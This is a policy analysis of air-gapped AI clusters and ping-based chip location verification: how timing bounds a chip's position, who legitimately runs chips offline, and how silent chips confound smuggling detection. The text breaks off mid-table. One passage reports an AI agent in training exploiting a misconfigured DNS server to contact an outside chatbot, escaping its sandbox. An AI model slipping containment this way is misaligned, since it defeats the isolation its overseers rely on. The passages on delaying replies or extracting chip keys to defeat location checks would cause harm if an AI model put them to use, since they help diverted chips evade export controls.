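# Air-gapped AI clusters and chip tracking: legitimate offline sites, exemptions and evasion

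## What is an air-gapped cluster, and why is it a problem for chip tracking?

An air-gapped AI cluster is a group of AI chips that work together inside a facility with no connection to any outside network. AI chips are data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators, that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. Most are in data centres with fast internet links. But intelligence agencies, armed forces, weapons laboratories and some industrial plants deliberately disconnect theirs, because a machine that outsiders can't reach over a network is much harder to spy on or sabotage. People have to carry updates and data into these facilities by hand.

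This arrangement conflicts with chip tracking, in which a law, licence condition or vendor programme requires someone to show where AI chips are after sale. The leading method has each chip answer a timed message over a network. A chip behind an air gap never gets the message, so it never answers, and neither does a smuggled chip whose new owner has disconnected it. Tracking is already moving into practice. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia will make its own tool for confirming the identity and location of its chips compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent them out.

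### Degrees of disconnection

An air gap is an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical connection, so that data crosses "only manually, under human control". This definition appears in the public *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It comes from CNSS (2015), the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets minimum standards for US government systems that handle classified information.

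The word "interface" fits because the definition describes a border with a procedure for crossing it, and files do cross. Another entry from the same source, NIST's *logical perimeter*, uses "air gap" for the point where someone with authority reviews what leaves a system.

The definition is incomplete because it doesn't mention radio. In 2022 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and the issuers of web security certificates agree on rules, discussed adding the words "or wirelessly". Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, proposed a stricter test: nobody should be able to overcome the separation without physical tampering that leaves tangible evidence, such as a cable that shouldn't be there. By that test, a server is not air-gapped if its network card is only disabled in software.

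Sites vary in how isolated they are. Under a full air gap, data enters or leaves only when a person carries it. A one-way link, usually called a data diode (NIST, *Data Diode*), is a device that lets data travel in only one direction. A factory might use one to send sensor readings out while nothing comes in. Because the link is physical and runs automatically, it fails both halves of the CNSS definition. An isolated private network connects machines over its own lines, sometimes between several buildings or cities, with no route to the internet. The least isolated is a connected site with filtered traffic, which is on the internet but has a firewall that restricts what may pass.

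Vendors use the term "air-gapped" inconsistently. *What is Air Gap Security?* (Danielson, 2025), a page from the security firm Huntress, includes systems that are only "logically" isolated. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists physical, logical and cloud air gaps, and acknowledges that the last two are less secure. Another vendor, OPSWAT, reserves the term for networks with no connectivity at all, which excludes those separated only by firewalls or software-defined boundaries. So a regulator can learn little from the word "air-gapped" in a brochure or licence application. For tracking purposes, the useful category is the offline site, meaning a facility whose chips cannot exchange messages with an outside verifier, whatever the reason.

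### Why governments want to know where the chips are

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022 to keep a technological lead and limit military uses of AI (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the controls, but it has no reliable way to see where a chip goes after the first export. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, and a chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Any of these sales could lead to diversion, in which a chip goes to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.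 Location checks would give BIS leads to investigate, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require them.

### How a ping bounds a chip's position

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared ways to check where a chip is: inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory software, and various kinds of geolocation. It found only physical inspection and ping-based location verification feasible. Satellite positioning works poorly because the signals often fail to get through data-centre walls and can be faked. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), written by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites researchers who faked them with about $200 of equipment.

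Pings are also cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than pings in the more than 10 million scenarios the CSET team simulated. Low cost is a large part of why proposals start with pings, and it makes a site that cannot answer them comparatively expensive to check.

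The method needs a chip that can prove its identity (called attestation) and a clock that the chip's owner does not control. An advanced AI chip holds a unique secret key, which it can use to sign messages with a signature that others can check but not forge. The clock is in a landmark server, a trusted machine at a known location.

In each exchange, the landmark server notes the time and sends the chip a challenge, which is an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot replay an old reply. No other device can answer in the chip's place as long as the key never leaves the chip, but this is the weak assumption. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), warn that someone with physical access might extract the key.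 They propose recognising each GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common type of AI chip) by small differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips, though only in small-scale tests.

What remains is arithmetic. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The measured time includes the journey out and the journey back, so only half of it counts towards the distance:

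maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in ms ÷ 2) = 100 × round-trip time in ms

A reply after 1 ms means the chip is within 100 km of the landmark server, and a reply after 10 ms means it is within 1,000 km. In either case, the chip could be anywhere within the given distance, even right beside the server.

Whether this is good enough depends on how far the landmark server is from the country it needs to rule out. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao on the Chinese coast, so a server in Seoul can rule out Qingdao if the reply arrives in under 6 ms. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a server there would need a reply in under 1 ms to rule out Kaliningrad.

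Replies take longer than the formula assumes because chips need time to sign them and internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS describes a packet from Moscow to New York that could travel 11,050 km, through Stockholm and Munich, to cover a straight-line distance of 7,500 km. In a worse case from the same report, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times further away. For 356 ms, the formula gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so that measurement doesn't rule out any location.

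Delay can only make the circle bigger, so the chip is still inside it. The chip could be outside only if the signal travelled part of the way by radio, which is faster than light in fibre. A cautious verifier can allow for this by assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, which makes the circle 50% wider (a radius of 150 km for each millisecond of round trip). But the check would then fail to clear many chips that are where they should be, perhaps more than half of them in the rough trials that IAPS ran.

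Several landmark servers locate a chip better than one, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested this on a rented cloud machine by drawing a circle around each measuring point and checking which of 12 data-centre locations, the true one and 11 decoys around the world, fitted all the circles. The true site fitted, but so did two of the decoys. One of the 169 measuring points gave a physically impossible result, probably because its registered location was wrong, and the fitting method discarded it. A landmark server very close to the chip can locate it much more precisely, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Voltgrid News reported that CSET puts the best accuracy in ordinary use at about 20 miles, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

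A cheating owner can easily delay a chip's reply, but a slower reply only widens the circle within which the chip could be. IAPS therefore suggests that a chip that takes longer than a set time to reply should be treated as having failed to show that it is outside a restricted country. The ping can clear a chip that is where it should be, but a slow reply does not by itself establish that a chip is in China.

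### What silence can mean

The slower a chip's reply, the wider the circle in which it could be located, and an air gap is the extreme case. The challenge never reaches the chip, so no reply comes back and the chip could be anywhere on Earth. Whether the check works for other arrangements depends on whether a message can reach the chip and return.

| Arrangement | What can cross | Result of an outside ping |
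|---|---|---|
| Full air gap | Only what a person carries | No reply |
| One-way link | Data in or data out, never both | No round trip to time |
| Isolated private network | Traffic between the network's own machines | No reply |
| Connected site with filtered traffic | Whatever the firewall allows | Works if the operator lets it through |

Some workarounds are possible, but they don't reliably locate a chip. Staff could carry the challenge in on a disk and carry the signed reply out, which would show that a working chip still holds the key but not how far away it is. If the round trip took an hour, the formula would place the chip within 360 million km, so it could be anywhere on Earth. A site with an outbound one-way link could have its chips send signed, timestamped messages, but the calculated distance would then depend on the chip's own clock, and a one-millisecond clock error would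 change the result by 200 km.

An air-gapped site's security depends on having no channel to the outside, so a ping is a problem there however little it reveals. Supporters of the method stress that a ping exposes none of the data on the chip, and Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that it would not even show exactly where the chip is. Those points address privacy but do little to solve the problem for air-gapped sites.

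The verifier therefore gets no response, which could have several causes. The chip may be running lawfully at an offline site. It may be in shipping or storage, since Avellar and Grunewald note that the method only works once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. It may have broken. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips, about the number that Nvidia's tool now covers, would lose about 450 a year to faults. Or the chip may be in a country where it is not allowed, with an owner who deliberately keeps it from responding.

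IAPS says regulators should be suspicious of chips that never report or that stop reporting. That is reasonable as long as few legitimately held chips are silent. Suppose smugglers hold 5,000 chips, all silent. If another 5,000 are silent for innocent reasons, an inspector who picks a silent chip at random has an even chance of finding a smuggled one. If 45,000 are silent for innocent reasons, the chance falls to one in ten, even though the smugglers have done nothing differently. Context helps somewhat, since a single chip that fails after two years of regular replies looks very different from a shipment of thousands that has never replied. But a large offline cluster looks exactly like that shipment.

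The consequences are more serious if a rule does more than flag unverified chips. IAPS describes one option, region locking, in which a chip stops working when nobody can verify its location. This would disable a smuggler's chips as intended, but it would also cause an outage at an air-gapped weapons laboratory.

This leaves two questions. The first is what lawful offline sites, such as classified data centres, could offer a tracking regime in place of a ping without opening the outside connection they are designed to avoid. Campaigners for the Chip Security Act at the CAIS Action Fund already suggest periodic on-site audits. The second is how well going offline hides unlawful use, since whoever runs a smuggled cluster must still buy, house and power it. The questions need separate answers, because a rule could treat every honest offline site fairly and still give smugglers a cover story,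 and going offline could be a poor way to hide even if no rule made an exception for it.

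## Who runs AI chips offline for legitimate reasons?

The best-documented lawful users of offline AI chips are governments that handle classified information. The biggest plans are American, and those chips stay in the United States, so an export rule may never apply to them. Allied governments have also bought systems, mostly from American suppliers, and an export tracking regime would have to account for those. Factories, banks and AI developers also have reasons to run chips offline, but it is much harder to tell how many do.

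### American classified clouds

US agencies keep secret files on networks that can't be reached from the internet. Analysts need AI models that can read those files, so the models and the chips that run them have to be on those networks too. Agencies can build their own data centres or rent a classified cloud, which a commercial provider runs on separate infrastructure for secret or top-secret data.

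Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, opened the first air-gapped commercial cloud for classified work, AWS Top Secret-East, in 2014. In 2017 it added a region (a group of data centres that customers use as one system) for secret data. It has since opened a second region at both the secret and top-secret levels. In late 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion more in AI and supercomputing for government customers and start building in 2026. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, using both Nvidia chips and Amazon's own Trainium chips.

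Amazon gave no chip count, but the power figure allows a rough estimate. If each chip takes 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, 1.3 gigawatts would run about 650,000 to 870,000 chips. Heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* explains that the total also covers AWS GovCloud, a region for sensitive but unclassified work, so not all of the chips would be offline. Amazon hasn't said how it will divide the capacity. If half went to the Secret and Top Secret regions, they would gain at least 325,000 offline chips, more than three times the number that Nvidia's location tool now covers.

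Microsoft, Google and Oracle compete with Amazon in this market. Microsoft also runs a top-secret cloud. Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that customers can install in their own buildings. It has top-secret authorisation, and Google more recently won Pentagon approval to handle secret data on it and on a smaller air-gapped appliance. Oracle sells "isolated regions", which offer the same services as its public cloud but have no internet connection. The customer, a partner or Oracle can operate them.

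The Pentagon assigns cloud services an impact level based on how sensitive their data is. Level 5 covers the most sensitive unclassified data. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. For chip tracking, the important step is from level 5 to level 6, because systems at level 6 and above normally have no route to the internet.

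Much military AI work is unclassified. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, is for sensitive but unclassified work (Konkel and Kelley 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). Over 1.3 million people used it in its first five months, according to the Pentagon's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Military users are therefore not necessarily offline, and a rule that exempted every military chip from pings would exempt many that could respond.

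On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on level 6 and level 7 networks. The companies are SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Any model on a network with no route to the internet has to run on chips inside that network, so the agreements imply a good deal of offline hardware, but outsiders can't tell how much. Breaking Defense reported that some companies were still finalising their contracts and that the Pentagon did not disclose start dates or payments. In July Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released no meaningful information about the contracts' safeguards or about how it uses the tools.

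These networks run current commercial models. Anthropic's Claude was already in use on them as part of Maven, Palantir's military data-analysis system, when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the company's limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the military had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By then, Maven's users had tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Running models like these offline requires modern AI chips, the kind that export controls cover.

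A rule limited to exports would affect the American sites only if chipmakers built a location check into every chip they sell, including those sold in the United States.

### Allied governments

Allied governments disconnect for the same reason, and most of the systems they have announced come from American companies. The clearest case is Asgard, a French supercomputer for military AI at Mont-Valérien, just outside Paris. Hewlett-Packard, an American company, designed the system, which has run on Nvidia GPUs since September 2025, according to *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Asgard is therefore an offline site outside the United States, full of the chips that a tracking regime is meant to follow.

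Bertrand Rondepierre, who leads the French defence ministry's AI agency, explained in a ministry interview why the agency needed the machine before it arrived. The agency works every day with large amounts of highly sensitive data, and it had no computer that was both powerful enough and allowed to hold classified information. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race* gives radar signals, underwater sound and video as examples of such data, and places the machine on an air-gapped classified network. French defence companies can also use the machine.

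Asgard would also be hard for a foreign official to check. The ministry's announcement, *la plus importante capacité de calcul classifiée dédiée à l'intelligence artificielle d'Europe* (2024), said that the computer would have no internet connection and that French citizens with security clearance would maintain it, so an American export inspector would presumably struggle to get in. Sébastien Lecornu, then the armed forces minister, also declined to give the computer's capacity, according to C4ISRNET's *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI* (2024).

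Other allies have bought classified clouds instead of a single supercomputer. Australia has ordered one from Amazon for its defence and intelligence agencies, and the Australian Government named AI among the technologies it hopes to use there. The Canberra Times' *Government invests $2b in secret cloud for national security* reported that the project involves three data centres. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) later signed an agreement with Google for a separate air-gapped cloud and said all specific details would remain "strictly confidential".

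Google has sold the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud to several militaries. It is supplying the UK Ministry of Defence and will hire a team in Britain to manage the system (Google Cloud, 2025). It also won a NATO contract to supply a centre that studies the lessons of the war in Ukraine (Google Cloud, 2025). The centre is in Bydgoszcz, Poland, and the air-gapped product includes Google's Gemini AI, according to Breaking Defense (2025). If the centre runs Gemini without an outside connection, it needs AI chips on site.

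An air-gapped cloud doesn't have to contain many AI chips, though. The German armed forces are buying two from Google, and heise online's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud* describes their use for SAP business software, which the military uses for logistics and administration. Ordinary processors can do that work. Nordot reported that the German federal government's IT centre is buying an air-gapped cloud worth about €410 million from Ionos, a German company, so that officials can reach secure databases. The price and the word "cloud" aren't enough evidence to count either purchase as a large AI cluster.

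Singapore's purchase is more clearly about AI. Its defence technology agency chose an isolated cloud region from Oracle (2025) and called the project a pilot. According to teiss' *Oracle to provide cloud computing, AI services to Singapore military*, Oracle's defence technology chief, Rand Waldron, said the company was taking its generative AI tools into such isolated environments. He also described software that searches video for faces and car details. Oracle wouldn't reveal the size of the deal.

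iTnews Asia's *DSTA deploys air-gapped cloud for Singapore's defence operations* reported that Singapore's defence cloud connects to other classified networks through encrypted devices. It is therefore an isolated private network, although Oracle calls it air-gapped.

The announcements and reports on these systems give the following figures:

| Buyer | Supplier | Status | Public figure |
|---|---|---|---|
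| Australia, defence and intelligence | Amazon | Expected by mid-2027 | At least A$2 billion over ten years |
| Australia, defence | Google | Signed December 2025 | Confidential |
| United Kingdom, defence | Google | Awarded September 2025 | £400 million |
| NATO | Google | Announced November 2025 | "Multi-million" dollars |
| Germany, armed forces | Google | Due by end of 2027 | Price undisclosed |
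| Singapore, defence | Oracle | Signed by March 2025 | Price undisclosed |
| France, defence | Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Orange | Running since September 2025 | Capacity undisclosed |

None of these figures is a chip count. The buyers treat the size of a system as secret, so they would probably resist a rule that made them report it. But every system in the table has an American supplier, which should know how many chips it installed, and the US government could ask for that number. It would cover only the original installation, so a regulator would still need some way to learn whether the chips were there a year later.

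### Factories, banks and other companies

The evidence that companies run industrial AI clusters offline is thin and comes from vendors, though several kinds of company would have reason to do so. An intruder who reached a power plant's control network could cause a blackout. A chip factory's process settings and a drug maker's unpublished compounds are valuable secrets, and a bank holds its customers' records.

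Oracle offers its isolated regions to private companies as well as governments. Deutsche Telekom's *Ultra-secure air-gapped Google Cloud hosted by T-Systems* advertises Google's product to the "most strictly regulated industries" and invites customers to apply for a trial. (T-Systems is Deutsche Telekom's IT services company.) The vendors evidently expect industrial customers, but a named factory with a working cluster would be much better evidence of industrial use.

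Oracle's regions start at three racks of equipment and the T-Systems service at four, according to their product descriptions. If every rack were one of Nvidia's large 72-GPU systems, the smallest installations would have 216 and 288 chips. The true numbers would be lower, because storage and ordinary servers take up some of the space. This may be enough for a company that only wants to run a finished model, for example to spot defects on a production line, but training a large model from scratch would take far more chips.

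Many companies can also meet their needs without offline chips. A power plant can send sensor readings out through a one-way link and analyse them on a connected computer elsewhere. It needs offline AI chips only if the model's output has to go back into the plant automatically.

*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped AI because the growing use of language models raises concerns about privacy, security and control over data. Those concerns are reasonable, but a company that only wants to avoid sending its data to an AI provider can run a model on its own servers behind a firewall, and those servers could still respond to a ping.

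Cost matters too. Even Google Cloud, which sells air-gapped systems, stated in the German parliament's lobbying register that the right solution depends on how sensitive the data is, and that tailoring it matters because of the customer's cost and effort. Military secrecy rules leave an agency little choice, whereas a company can decide that a firewall is good enough. I expect industrial sites to be numerous but small, and many of the security-conscious ones to be connected to outside networks.

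### AI developers that protect their models

An AI developer's main secret is its model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and ignore the developer's safeguards.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection for model weights. According to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, a developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 is meant for a developer that is a priority target of a state's hackers.

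The case for an air gap comes from level 5, which concerns the most capable attackers. An internet-connected model depends on software that outsiders can probe, and a state has the resources to search for flaws that nobody else has found. RAND judged that protecting such a model against these attackers was not yet feasible, SecurityWeek reported. It proposed measures that included completely isolated networks, and suggested that putting them all in place could take five years.

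The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a design for this. The developer trains its models and uses them internally on a network with no outside connection. The network contains "weight enclaves", more tightly restricted areas for the machines that handle the weights directly. Staff must test and sign all code before it runs there. The network can span several data centres and offices, connected by encrypted links, so it could be a very large offline site.

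An air gap helps most with models that a developer keeps for itself, because a developer that sells access to a model over the internet has to put a copy of the weights on connected servers, where the state's hackers can try again. An air gap also protects research ideas less well than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that such ideas are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can pass some of them on.

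It is hard to judge how urgent the threat of weight theft is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed public cases as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that no thefts have occurred, since a competent thief would try to leave no trace and a victim might keep quiet. Security practices still need improvement, as the speaker in the FAR.AI talk said that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' laptops. OpenAI has cut its frontier training off from the live internet, but it did so to contain the model after one gained access it should not have had.

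### How much offline demand is outside the United States?

The allied contracts don't give chip counts, but two have prices that can be used to estimate them. The UK's £400 million (roughly $540 million) and Australia's A$2 billion (roughly $1.3 billion) total about $1.8 billion, which has to pay for buildings, ordinary servers, software and staff as well as AI chips. If 10% to 30% goes on AI chips, at about $50,000 each including a share of the server and network, the two contracts would buy about 3,600 to 10,800 chips.

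The other governments' spending is mostly secret. If it is one to three times the value of these two contracts, the total is about 7,000 to 43,000 chips. The share, the price per chip and the multiplier are all guesses, so only the order of magnitude is at all reliable.

The French supercomputer EXA1-HE allows a rough check of the range. It serves the simulation programme of the military division of CEA, France's atomic energy commission, according to Digitalisation World's *CEA and Eviden launch Phase 2 of the EXA1 Supercomputer Program*. Wiber (2025), in *CEA Computing Complex Site Update*, lists 672 nodes with Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips and a peak of 180 petaflops from the GPUs. That is about 268 teraflops per node, which matches four GPUs at Nvidia's rating of 67 teraflops each, or about 2,700 GPUs in total. The machine may not be offline, but it shows how many chips a large military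 programme buys. If ten allied governments each had one offline machine of that size, they would hold about 27,000 chips, which is within the range.

For comparison, Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips and the allied governments' offline chips were the only silent ones, at least nine in ten silent chips would be smuggled. The actual share is harder to determine, because broken and stored chips would also be silent, and many of the smuggled chips are too old to have been part of any tracking regime. Still, allied governments alone are unlikely to have enough offline chips to make silence useless as a sign of smuggling.

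Including companies could make the estimate much larger. If 1,000 industrial sites abroad each had three full racks of AI chips, they would hold 216,000 chips, five times the top of the government range. The estimate leaves industry out because there is no good basis for choosing 1,000 sites over 50.

It also leaves out AI developers. If one developer built an air-gapped training cluster of 100,000 chips in an allied country, that alone would more than triple even the highest government figure.

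## How large a cluster has been run fully offline?

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, appears to be the largest offline machine with a published chip count. It has 44,544 AI chips and has run classified work since 2025. Tens of thousands of chips can therefore work together without the internet, but El Capitan's main job is simulating physics. The public evidence for offline AI involves fewer chips. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico runs a commercial language model on a classified machine with 2,560 AI chips. There is no well-documented case of anyone training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) entirely offline.

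### El Capitan

The US government built El Capitan to help maintain its ageing nuclear weapons and design new ones. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 AMD chips in the machine. Each chip combines a GPU with an ordinary processor. Lockwood's *El Capitan* lists 11,136 nodes, or separate computers within the machine, with four chips each.

El Capitan drew 29.7 megawatts in the benchmark result listed in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. That is about 670 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the power used by the rest of the machine. Lockwood puts the peak at 34.8 megawatts. The machine is cut off from outside data networks, but Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) reports that its electricity comes from the local grid.

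El Capitan ran on an unclassified network before it was taken offline. LeGendre and Bertsch (2025) report in *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* that the hardware began to arrive in March 2024. Administrators got access in June, and the first users followed. Livermore formally accepted the machine in October and kept it on the unclassified network until 16 March 2025. This gave staff most of a year to find faults and adapt their software before isolation made the work harder.

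Scientists used this period for open research. One team built a tsunami warning system that won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026).

The switch to the laboratory's Secure Computing Facility began on 17 March 2025. Staff presumably changed the network connections without moving the 87 racks. England, Tomaschke and Futral (2025) warned users in *El Capitan Systems LC User Meeting* that the main file system would start again empty. They expected regular production work to begin in September. By the summer, LeGendre and Bertsch reported that the first classified users were running jobs.

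Some public evidence also suggests that the whole machine has run a single job since the switch. In July 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Scaling El Capitan ATPESC 2025* (2025) still gave its benchmark speed as 1.742 exaflops, or 1.742 quintillion calculations per second. By November, the TOP500 figure had risen to 1.809 exaflops. Livermore probably made the faster run inside the secure facility, although it could have submitted an older result late. The benchmark spreads a single calculation across the machine, so it tests whether the chips can work together. But Lockwood records that the 2024 run took only 1.75 hours, whereas training a large AI model can take months.

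### What AI work has El Capitan done?

The largest documented AI project on El Capitan predicted the shapes of proteins, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) states that this happened before the machine was dedicated to classified national security work. The system made 2,400 predictions per second and produced a 1.6-petabyte dataset, according to the laboratory. The dataset is for distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, so El Capitan was mainly running a finished model to make training data for a new one, OpenFold3.

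Some open projects may not have finished before the switch. England and colleagues' March 2025 plan listed completing the Gordon Bell entries among the first tasks after it, so some unclassified research may have run inside the secure facility for a few weeks.

Most of the evidence from the classified period is about tools and plans. In October 2025 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) offered users of El Capitan and its sister machines an optimised version of PyTorch, the standard software for building and training AI models. Livermore's slides from July list AI training as one reason to run large sets of simulations. The idea is to run a simulation many times with slightly different inputs, then train a model to predict the results much faster than the simulation can.

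Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) also planned "intelligent AI assistants trained on classified data". Its staff have since demonstrated an AI agent that turns a written request into a simulation of a nuclear fusion experiment and summarises the expected energy yield. They showed it at a public conference, so it is weak evidence of what classified users run.

### Venado and Mission at Los Alamos

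Los Alamos National Laboratory provides much better evidence of offline AI. Its Venado supercomputer has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each pairing a CPU with a GPU. Venado was also used first for open science, including research on materials, disease treatment and energy grids. In January 2025 the lab announced an agreement to use OpenAI's models on Venado and a plan to move the machine to a classified network.

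Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by 28 August 2025 Venado had moved and was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Users normally reach o3 through OpenAI's internet-connected servers, but this copy ran on Venado's GPUs, so OpenAI must have allowed the model's weights onto the classified machine. The laboratory planned to use Venado to study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats.

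Researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, share Venado. They probably reach it over secure lines between the sites, which would make it part of an isolated private network rather than a machine sealed in one room, but an outside verifier's ping would fail in both cases.

Venado may divide its 2,560 chips among several copies of o3 rather than use them all for one task. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, but suppose it has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and stores each in one byte, for a total of one terabyte. At roughly 100 gigabytes of fast memory per chip, ten chips could hold the weights, and 16 would leave some memory for the computation. At 16 chips per copy, Venado could run 160 separate copies. An operator can serve more users offline by adding copies, without needing one enormous cluster.

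Los Alamos National Laboratory is building a supercomputer called Mission, which it says will run "exclusively in the classified space" and replace an older machine, Crossroads, when it starts work in 2027. Mission's first part, Starlight, was due in late 2026. The laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) describes Starlight as two racks of Nvidia's NVL72 system, which would be 144 GPUs at the standard 72 per rack.

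Starlight has far fewer GPUs than Venado, but the laboratory expects each one to deliver over 12 times the AI performance of a Venado GPU. At that rate, Starlight would match about 1,700 of Venado's GPUs, or two-thirds of the machine. A rule with thresholds based only on chip count would therefore greatly underestimate the computing power of a site like this. The rest of Mission will follow in 2027 and 2028.

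### OpenAI's training without live internet access

OpenAI has cut its training clusters off from the live internet, which looks at first like a far larger example of offline AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains the policy. The company considers this the most responsible way to train frontier models for now, given the state of safety research and monitoring, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report.

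The Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes three layers of isolation. A sandbox limits which files, tools and networks a model can use. Virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computers. Network and cloud settings block traffic between the whole cluster and the internet. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that models that need to practise web searches use a stored copy of the web.

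None of these layers is an air gap, because OpenAI keeps some outside connections and blocks the model from using them. Kitson reports that the company doesn't consider complete isolation feasible at present because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections.

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training found a badly configured DNS server, part of the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job, 日本時事新聞 reported. Behind a true air gap, the same configuration error would not have let the agent reach the chatbot, because there would have been no outside connection.

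OpenAI also isolates a model only until it passes a safety review. Employees then use it outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code.

For chip tracking, it matters whether the chips themselves are isolated or only the model running on them. OpenAI's clusters resemble the connected sites with filtered traffic described earlier, whose chips could answer a ping if the operator let it through. OpenAI might reasonably be reluctant to allow this, since a model could exploit any permitted route. But blocking the ping would be OpenAI's choice, and a regulator could negotiate over that more easily than over an air gap at a weapons laboratory.

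### Comparison with the largest connected clusters

El Capitan ranked second in the November 2026 TOP500, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), but that doesn't make it the world's second-largest AI cluster. The TOP500 measures the high-precision arithmetic that simulations need, and many of the biggest AI clusters don't appear in it. The top-ranked system, LineShine in Shenzhen, has no GPUs or other accelerators, according to 翁's *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (2026). The TOP500's organisers say that more and more new hardware is going into AI clusters.

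翁 also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has AI computing capacity equal to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. An El Capitan chip is roughly equal to an H100, based on AMD's and Nvidia's ratings for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. El Capitan therefore has about 0.3% of the world's capacity, and Venado about 0.02%.

Individual connected sites are also much larger. OpenAI lists a site in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers among its largest machines for training frontier models. Crusoe, which developed the Abilene site, announced in 2025 that it would expand the site to 1.2 gigawatts, about 35 times El Capitan's peak power. At full size, the gap in AI performance would be even wider, because the newer Nvidia chips at Abilene do more AI work per watt.

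The commercial classified clouds could hold more AI chips than El Capitan, but their operators don't publish counts. The largest publicly documented offline cluster has about 45,000 chips of an older generation, while the largest connected sites use hundreds of megawatts or more.

### Four claims about offline AI

People who say that large AI clusters can run offline may mean several different things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

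| Claim | Best public evidence | Documented scale | Strength |
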